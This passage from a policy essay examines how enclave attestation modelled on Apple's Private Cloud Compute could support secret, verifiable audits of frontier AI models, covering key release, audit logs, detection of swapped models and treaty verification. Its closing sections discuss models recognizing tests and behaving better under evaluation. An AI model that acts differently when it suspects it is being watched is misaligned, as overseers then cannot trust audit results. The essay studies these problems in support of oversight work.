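At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about one terabyte. An accelerator, the GPU or similar chip that runs the model, might have 192 gigabytes of memory. Six of them hold 1,152 gigabytes, enough for the weights but with little working space left, and a typical server has eight.

| Bytes per parameter | Size of the weights | Fewest accelerators | Space left in a server with eight |
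| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 500 GB | 3 | 1,036 GB |
| 1 | 1,000 GB | 6 | 536 GB |
| 2 | 2,000 GB | 11 | Does not fit |

The one-byte version therefore fits in one server, which makes the audit much simpler. PCC on Google Cloud already uses NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which can encrypt the links between the GPUs in a server. The two-byte version would need at least two servers and protected connections between them.

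Moving and checking the weights should take far less time than the weeks that lawyers and engineers might spend agreeing on the program. A connection of 10 gigabits per second could deliver a terabyte in a little over 13 minutes, and hashing it at two gigabytes per second would take another eight.

### Refusing to send secrets to unapproved software

An iPhone sends a request only to a node that attests to software in Apple's log. In an audit, the developer's key server would apply the same kind of rule before releasing the weights, and the regulator's computer would do so before releasing the questions. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* describes a similar arrangement, in which a change to the relevant software can change whether a key is released. If the cloud company added a program that copied prompts, the software's measurement should change and the key server should withhold the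 key.

An audit needs a stricter rule than PCC's because a log entry shows only that somebody published the software. The write-up of Mortensen's talk by AI Engineer includes a short program that accepts software only if it is in the log and also on a list that the user has reviewed. Each side of an audit could adopt this rule and add the ledger of machines:

release = valid attestation ∧ m ∈ L ∧ m ∈ R ∧ c ∈ H

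Here m is the program's measurement, L is the log, R is a list of reviewed programs, c is the machine and H is the ledger. The developer and the regulator each keep their own R, so a program gets both secrets only if both have approved it. Husain and Nguyen point out that a client can't reject a logged but harmful program unless something outside the attestation marks it as unacceptable. Each side's list would do this if its reviewers had understood the program.

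The people who control the keys are another risk. NVIDIA says its design doesn't protect against a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release system. Apple requires staff from three teams at its ceremony for certifying new servers, and a developer could require a similar quorum to release its weights.

### A log of every audit

PCC's log records software releases. An audit log would also record hashes of the model's weights and the tests, along with the results. Anyone could later confirm that a published score belonged to a particular model and had not been changed.

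The log should also record the start of every official test. Otherwise, a developer could test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. If the server had to log a numbered entry before it received the questions, an abandoned test would leave an entry without a result. If the law kept scores confidential, the log could contain a hash of them instead.

Neither the developer nor the regulator should keep this log alone, because whoever did could show different versions to different people. AI Engineer lists Sigsum and Sigstore's Rekor as logs that developers outside Apple can use. Independent witnesses would still have to compare the versions of the log that each side sees.

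### Known machines and several manufacturers

A ledger of machines like the one for PCC on Google Cloud would let a frontier developer refuse to send its weights to an unlisted server. The developer might accept only two or three listed machines, each of which an inspector had examined in a secure building.

The developer, the regulator and the cloud company should all have to sign each new entry in the ledger. Entries also need expiry dates, because the ledger is append-only and nobody can delete the entry for a machine that someone has tampered with. They can only add a notice that the machine should no longer be trusted.

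An audit could also borrow the two-vendor rule that Apple uses on Google's servers, which would make a false attestation harder to produce. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the whole audit on several vendors' machines, which makes the result harder to fake but a leak more likely. If each of three vendors' enclaves has an independent 5% chance of being broken, the chance that an attacker could fake all three results is about 0.01%. But all three machines receive the weights and questions, so the chance that at least one leaks them is about 14%. For a secret model, it is safer to require several vendors' evidence about one machine.

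Using more vendors also means trusting more firmware and supply chains, as Husain and Nguyen note about the Google servers. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, wants providers to let customers attest everything the protection relies on, not just the customer's own program. An audit could reuse the open-source host software that Google Cloud and Apple built for PCC, so the developer and the regulator would have less code to write and argue over.

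### Deleting the secrets

An audit server would delete the weights and questions much as a PCC node deletes a request. The cloud company might still have encrypted copies of both on its disks, but it couldn't read them without the keys.

Retaining no data is easier to arrange for an audit than for PCC, because PCC nodes have to serve many users and keep running, while an audit server runs one job and can then shut down. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, each user session gets a fresh enclave with empty memory and no permanent storage. The audit program could have the same limits, and both sides could check them before releasing anything. These limits matter more than a signed statement of deletion afterward, because no attestation can prove that a secret no longer exists anywhere.

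Deleting everything could also make disputes hard to settle, because the regulator would need to repeat the test on the same weights if the developer challenged a score. For a fixed period, the developer should have to keep its own copy of the audited weights, and the regulator should have to keep its questions and the secret random number. The logged hashes would show whether each side had handed over the original material.

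### Letting outsiders attack the system

Auditors of an AI model could follow Apple's example and publish the audit program with a small public model and invented questions, so that outsiders could attack it without putting the real weights or questions at risk. The most useful bounties would reward extracting weights through the scores, exposing the questions to the developer, or getting the server to sign a false score.

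Publication should come before step 4, without PCC's delay of up to 90 days, and early enough for people to examine the program. The public body or an independent fund should pay the bounties and decide who takes part, because a developer in charge of them could exclude researchers who had embarrassed it.

Researchers would also need to test the actual server, because a copy may not reproduce faults like the skipped signature check that Dittmar and colleagues found in PCC's live service. They could get access to an audit server between tests, when it holds no secrets, much as Apple plans to allow with its Google nodes.

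### Inspecting the machines again

A recurring review like the one Ernst & Young does of PCC could check who approved an audit server, who controlled the developer's keys and whether anyone opened the machine. Unlike Ernst & Young's reports, it should also cover the building's security and let the regulator rely on the findings.

The LessWrong essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* says that Apple repeats its circuit board scans on a sample of servers after they go into service. If someone has tampered with one of 100 servers, a sample of 10 has only a 10% chance of including it. An audit needs so few servers that inspectors could examine all of them before and after every test.

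### Is it the model the public uses?

Even a perfect audit shows only how one set of weights performed. The Future of Life Institute's *hardware backed compute governance*, written with the company Mithril Security, points out that even a well-meaning developer cannot guarantee that the model it deployed is the one that met the safety requirements.

A logged hash could link the audited model to the one the public uses. In the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, the public service's enclave runs only weights that match the hash. Each answer also comes with a signed statement that links the prompt, the answer, the model and its audit result. A user who received dangerous advice could take this statement to the regulator as proof that the audited model produced the advice.

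This works only if the production servers attest to their weights and somebody checks the attestations. Otherwise, a developer could run the audited model on 1,000 attested servers and a different model on 1,000 unattested ones, and the second group wouldn't appear in the log. PCC avoids this problem because iPhones won't connect to a server that doesn't attest. A chatbot's app could have the same rule, but the developer usually writes the app, so outsiders would have to inspect it too. Companies that connect their own software to the model could check the attestations themselves.

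A regulator could also send ordinary-looking requests and check the attestations that come back. The developer must not be able to recognize these requests, or it could serve the audited model only to inspectors. PCC's anonymous tokens and relays would help by hiding who sent them.

Gloria Z warns in the post for MIRI that two models with very different behavior could share a hash if it didn't cover the order of their numbers. For example, suppose software arranges a file containing 1, 2, 3, 4 in a square. The first column is 1 and 3 if the software fills the square row by row, but 1 and 2 if it goes column by column, so the same file produces different calculations. The log entry should therefore also cover the model's layout, its number format and how it splits text into tokens.

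The developer's standing instructions and safety filters affect the model's answers too, and may change every week. If a single hash covered the model, instructions and filters, each small edit would look like a new model. Separate hashes would show which part had changed, so the regulator could decide whether the change required a new audit.

### Checking without attested servers

Most public AI services don't give users such attestations, so a regulator may want another way to detect a switched model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested several methods. Statistical comparisons of answers became much weaker when the provider switched models for only a random subset of requests. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens worked well, even for detecting a compressed copy, but the auditor needed a reference copy of the right model. The paper concludes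 that no software method works reliably against a determined provider and that enclaves offer the strongest protection.

An audit server could provide reference probabilities for checking the public service. The developer would load the logged weights onto the server again, and the regulator would compare the server's probabilities with those from the public service. This would require the service to reveal its probabilities and the developer to cooperate each time.

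*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses cryptographic methods instead of trusted hardware to check the computation behind a small fraction of requests, and reports that this reduces the service's throughput by less than 1%. The system is designed to catch providers that substitute cheaper models or overcharge for tokens. Random checks should be good at catching substitution because it pays only if the provider does it often. If 1% of answers come from the wrong model, 500 perfect checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If the provider switches models for one request in 100,000, the chance is about 0.5%. A developer trying to hide a dangerous ability might need to switch models only that rarely.

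*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly says outsiders might be able to detect significant changes to a model's weights from its answers, but calls for more research on the limits of such methods. For now, these methods are a useful check on companies that haven't put their service in enclaves, but they provide weaker evidence than a matching hash on every server.

### Proposals that build on PCC

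Schnabl and colleagues cite PCC as a precedent for their published test environment. They argue that enclave audits could move much of the cost from regulators with small budgets to developers, and that better protection for secrets might make companies more willing to enter regulated markets. They suggest that future laws could explicitly endorse these audits.

In a post for MIRI, Gloria Z considers whether PCC and similar services could help countries verify compliance with an AI treaty. An auditor would request an attestation, check it and compare the software with a public record, roughly as an iPhone already does. A company could let a treaty inspector do this for all its servers without revealing anyone's conversations. The approved software might also have to run safety filters and log how much computation it used.

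The argument is partly economic. Companies are building private AI services because customers want them, so governments might get much of the verification equipment without forcing companies to develop it. In December 2025, *private ai clouds are the future of inference* gave a roughly 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch such services by mid-2027, and OpenAI began testing one in November 2026.

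The post also acknowledges that an attestation describes only one virtual machine, and the same physical server could be running another that the inspector doesn't know about. If a data center had 10,000 GPUs that each performed 10¹⁵ operations per second, and its owner hid 1% of their work, the hidden part would perform 10¹⁷ operations per second. In about 116 days it would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty that MIRI has proposed. Gloria Z suggests measuring power and network use, repeating randomly chosen calculations, and testing whether a GPU really has the declared model in its memory. None of these methods yet gives a tight limit on hidden work.

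A treaty also has to withstand governments with physical access to the machines and influence over chip makers. Gloria Z thinks relying only on manufacturers from one country would probably be unacceptable, and Intel, NVIDIA and Google are all American. Companies have little commercial reason to defend against such attackers, so customer demand is unlikely to produce the necessary defenses. The LessWrong essay's author knew of no general-purpose enclave that could withstand $10,000 worth of physical attacks. ANSSI advises users to adopt confidential computing only when the expected benefits exceed the costs, taking the remaining risks into account.

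*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) does not mention PCC but addresses the same weakness. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but not for secrets that the United States or China would try hard to steal. For those, he proposes that hardware record hashes of a country's computations as they happen. The country would later bring the original data to a secure data center that both sides oversee, where computers would check the data against the hashes and run the agreed tests. Neither side would control the inspection site alone, but both would still have to trust the equipment that recorded the hashes.

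Harack also says that the method from the 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK institute could be used at scale today, but *Frontier AI Auditing* says such methods must become much more efficient before they can handle frontier models. The low overhead that Trask and colleagues cite suggests that speed is a smaller obstacle, but their Gemini trial used only one GPU, so it does not yet establish Harack's claim. A sensible next step would be a test on a single eight-GPU server, which could hold a trillion-parameter model without the difficulty of connecting several machines.

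## PCC features that would fail or have to change

An audit could borrow PCC's log and its machine checks with fairly small changes. Several other features suit a company that wants to prove its restraint to its users, but would cause problems on a server shared by a developer and a regulator that distrust each other. Engineers could fix some of these problems, but others would remain even if the machine worked perfectly.

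### Approving the software

Apple alone approves PCC's software, even on Google's servers. This works because Apple is the one promising users privacy, but in an audit neither the regulator nor the AI developer could safely give the other that control.

The best reply is to require both approvals, as in the worked example. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the only special power of the party that launches the enclave is to turn it off.

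The audit program also depends on firmware, which normally only the chip's manufacturer can approve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that it may be possible to revoke the manufacturer's key and let a chosen verifier approve firmware instead. Trask and colleagues worry less about the lowest layers, because every customer gets the same firmware and a cloud company can't give one victim a special version. That is a good reason to worry less about a dishonest cloud company, but it doesn't rule out tampering by a manufacturer acting under government orders.

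Joint approval also gives each side a veto. A developer that expected a bad result could spend months objecting to harmless code, and even an urgent security fix would need both signatures. A neutral laboratory could hold a third key, with any two of the three enough to approve a program. But then the regulator and the laboratory could approve a program that the developer thought would leak its weights, and the developer would probably refuse to send them. Engineers can implement either rule, but legislators would have to decide who has final authority to approve a program and what happens to a developer that refuses to send its weights.

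### One machine with everything on it

PCC's target diffusion limits what an attacker can get from one node. But an audit server holds the complete weights and all the questions, and an attacker may know where it is and when the test will run.

An audit server in the developer's own data center would add little risk to the weights, because they are already on every server that runs the model for the public. If a developer uses 1,000 such servers, an audit adds only one more. But the developer could physically attack the machine to get the regulator's questions. If the server were in a government building, the regulator could attack it to get the weights. A site guarded by both sides would reduce both risks but cost much more.

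The regulator can also limit its loss by using only part of its question bank each time. If it drew 1,000 questions at random from 10,000, a break-in would expose only a tenth of the bank, but the margin of error on a score near 50% would rise from about one percentage point to about three. The developer can't limit its loss this way, because the test needs the whole model. Spreading the model over several servers doesn't help much if they are side by side in one building. Engineers can therefore make a break-in less likely, but they can't, even in principle, make one that exposes the weights much less damaging.

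### Exploring a model with approved code only

PCC nodes run only code that Apple signed in advance, and nobody can log in. An auditor following up a clue needs more freedom. Suppose a model refuses a question about weapons in English but gives a less clear refusal in another language. The auditor might want to inspect the activations at that point, change some of them and ask again, with each step depending on the result of the last.

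Waiting for approval of every new script would use up scarce time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. If each script had taken a day to approve, the two groups could have run only a few experiments in sequence.

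Simply allowing logins would be dangerous because, as Trask and colleagues point out, an administrator who could log in to an enclave could change the program after the other party had checked its hash. PCC's strictness isn't unusual. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for only signed code to run on AI chips in the protected area that holds the weights, and suggests limiting those chips to operations that can't leak data, alone or in combination.

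A reasonable compromise is to approve a tool instead of every experiment. The tool could accept a fixed set of commands, such as running a prompt, summarizing the activations in one layer, or altering them by a chosen amount. Charnock and colleagues use the term "structured access" for this kind of arrangement, in which evaluators study a model's internals through an interface without receiving the weights. The attestation would identify the tool but not the auditor's commands, so the server would also have to sign a record of those commands. Building this system is a hard engineering problem because the auditor keeps the commands secret, so the developer has to rely on the tool to block harmful combinations. An entirely new research method would still have to wait for approval.

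Fine-tuning a model also needs more memory than running it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes running the whole fine-tuning process inside enclaves as impractical for large models because of memory limits and slow speed. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter because it stores gradients and running averages along with the weights. A trillion-parameter model would therefore need about 16 terabytes, or 84 accelerators with 192 gigabytes each, whereas storing only its weights at one byte per parameter takes six. Some methods freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, which needs far less extra memory and might be enough to test whether a little training removes a model's refusals.

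Trail of Bits' concern about training on PCC matters less here. Unlike a commercial service, an audit doesn't need the altered copy of the model afterward, so the server can destroy it.

### Keeping records

Deleting everything suits a user who wants an email summarized, but an auditor may have to explain a result years later. The developer and the regulator can each keep their own material, as in the worked example, but the model's answers exist only on the server. If the server deletes them, nobody can find out why the model failed 40 questions in one category, or whether the grading program made a mistake.

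The server could encrypt a transcript before it shuts down and split the key, so that neither side could read the transcript without the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system much like Harack's, with devices that hash everything passing through a data center's outside connections. The verifier could later pick random records to check. If 0.1% were false, checking 3,200 would give a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

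The two sides could also settle a dispute by repeating the test, but a model usually picks its words partly at random and may answer differently the second time. The server would also have to record the random numbers, and even then small differences in hardware or software can change an answer. These are engineering problems, but a sealed transcript also gives thieves a lasting target, which PCC avoids by keeping nothing.

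### What the results give away

Even a perfectly protected server has to release something, and the outputs that help an auditor most are often the most revealing. For the earlier test, with 10,000 questions and 300-token answers, the sizes are roughly as follows, assuming two bytes for each activation or log-probability:

| Output | Approximate size |
| --- | --- |
| 20 scores | 23 bytes |
| All the answers | 12 megabytes |
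| Activations from one layer, at 10,000 numbers per token | 60 gigabytes |
| Log-probabilities of 100,000 possible tokens at every step | 600 gigabytes |

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a possible next token. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could use these numbers to work out a model's size and details of its architecture. One method exploits the model's last step, which turns a list of perhaps 10,000 internal numbers into a score for each of 100,000 tokens. This step uses the same table of weights every time, so the 100,000 scores can vary in only 10,000 independent ways. Someone who collects enough sets of scores can count those ways to learn the length of the internal list, which a developer may consider a trade secret.

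The server could release summaries instead, but a harmless-looking summary can amount to a copy of the secret, as the 48 KB gradient that Husain and Nguyen saved did. Strictly limiting the size of the released data is safer than judging whether the data look harmless. At 23 bytes per audit, copying a terabyte of weights through the scores would take more than 40 billion audits, though a single byte could still reveal a small secret, such as the number of layers in the model.

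Anything an auditor learns about a model's internals is also information about the developer's secret. Engineers can set the limit on what the auditor learns wherever the two sides agree, but they can't remove this conflict.

### Public software and secret tests

An audit program could be as open to inspection as PCC's software if the questions were kept outside it as encrypted data. The grading rules would have to stay secret too. If a rule searched the answers for a particular chemical's name, for instance, a developer who saw it would know what to train the model to avoid. Outsiders could check that the program protected the questions, but not that the questions were sensible or the grading fair.

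The regulator could publish each set of questions and rules after retiring it, and the hash in the log would prove that it had used that set. For most subjects, secrecy would then only delay public inspection. Some questions about biological weapons should never become public, so a second group of experts with security clearance would have to review them, and everyone else would have to trust that group.

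### Who would do the checking

Every iPhone that uses PCC checks the node automatically, and Apple gives researchers free tools and the chance of a large reward. Far fewer people would study an audit program that ran twice a year. If each person who examines a system has an independent 1% chance of noticing a fault, a thousand people would almost certainly find it, while three would have about a 3% chance.

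Little of this checking seems to happen by default. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 enclave deployments and could reproduce the software of only ten, three of them with unpublished information from the developers. For 88 of the deployments, the developers hadn't provided both the source code and a reference version to compare with. Only one of the 12 developers they interviewed said that reproducibility was a priority.

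The two sides of an audit have much stronger reasons to check than an ordinary user does, and each can hire experts. Trask and colleagues add that if the software is reproducible, one honest person can expose a substitution by rebuilding the software and publishing the mismatch. Finding security flaws takes more work, but paid reviewers could do much of it, as NCC Group (2025) did for Google's Private AI Compute. An audit system could also share as much software as possible with commercial AI services, whose customers and outside researchers would then find many of the same faults.

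Money and good design could therefore solve most of this problem. But paid reviewers usually examine what their contract covers. Dittmar and colleagues found PCC's skipped signature check because they were free to try things that Apple hadn't asked anyone to test. An audit system should therefore also be open to uninvited researchers.

### Models outside the audit

An attestation can't show that the developer has no other models. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this problem "portfolio blindness". Companies have intermediate versions, internal research models and versions for particular customers, and an internal tool may have broader permissions than the public product. A flawless audit of the public model would leave all of these untested.

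The machine cannot overcome this limit even in principle, but a regulator can look for other evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends examining how much computing hardware a company has and how it divides it among projects, because gaps in the accounts may be a sign of deception. The network devices that Cankaya and colleagues propose would help inside a declared data center but would not reveal an undeclared one.

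Hidden computers are especially hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40% of that speed, 10,000 chips would perform 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Citing these figures, the paper concludes that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

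A national regulator auditing one company has an easier job than treaty inspectors, since it may be able to demand invoices and question staff. Treaty inspectors would need ways to search for secret projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify such agreements, with separate groups for finding covert projects and checking declared chips. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes a "treaty-grade" level of assurance that would combine several kinds of evidence. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this level includes surprise inspections, hardware attestation and continuous monitoring for deception, but is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

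### The choice of tests

Attestation proves that the agreed test ran, but people have to decide whether the test was worth running. The signature on a score from ten spelling questions would be just as valid as the signature on a score from a serious safety test. *Trusting What You Cannot See* notes that red-team tests, in which people try to provoke bad behavior, cover only known threats.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also warns that auditors can easily examine what is easiest to understand instead of what is most dangerous. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in one chat may still help if someone splits the task into small steps across several chats. Enclaves could make this problem worse, because the easiest test to run inside an enclave is a fixed list of questions for a single model. A regulator under pressure to produce a verifiable result might choose that test over a less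 tidy investigation of the whole system.

Keeping the tests secret lets the regulator add new questions without warning the developer, but it doesn't help with dangers the regulator hasn't thought of.

### Behaving differently under test

A model may also recognize a test and behave better than it would in real use. Comparing hashes could not reveal this, even in principle, because the weights would be identical in both cases.

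*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. The probability that a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Within each of the three families of closed models, the newest did best. Because the models were asked directly, these results measure how well they can spot tests, not how often they do so unprompted or act on it.

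The evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models differed by more than 1% between settings in how often they complied with requests. It also cites research in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the activations linked to recognizing a test changed how safely the models behaved. An auditor would need white-box access to repeat those experiments on a secret model.

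Developers can look for warning signs in what a model writes. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares safety tests with real use by how often the Beam model mentions being tested. The rates were similar except in a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The report adds that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

Running the same software in the audit and in the public service would remove some clues that the model is being tested, but the questions alone may be enough to reveal it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) suggests that this problem is partly unavoidable, because many dangerous tasks rarely come up in real use and a model could reasonably suspect a test when given one.

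The most promising answer is to test with real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, after removing identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. In these tests, the new models mentioned being tested about as rarely as they did in real use.

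Most predictions were within two to five times the real rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of one kind of cheating per 100,000 replies, when the real figure was 35.2. Overall, the predictions for that model were no better than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model, though they did better on behaviors whose rates changed substantially. The method is also less suited to rare disasters, which may not appear even in a million ordinary conversations.

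A regulator could run such a test in an enclave, which would protect the users' conversations along with the weights. But the method needs recent conversations, and a service that followed PCC's rules would have deleted them. The regulator would have to use public collections of chats instead, and Williams and colleagues found that these gave weaker predictions.
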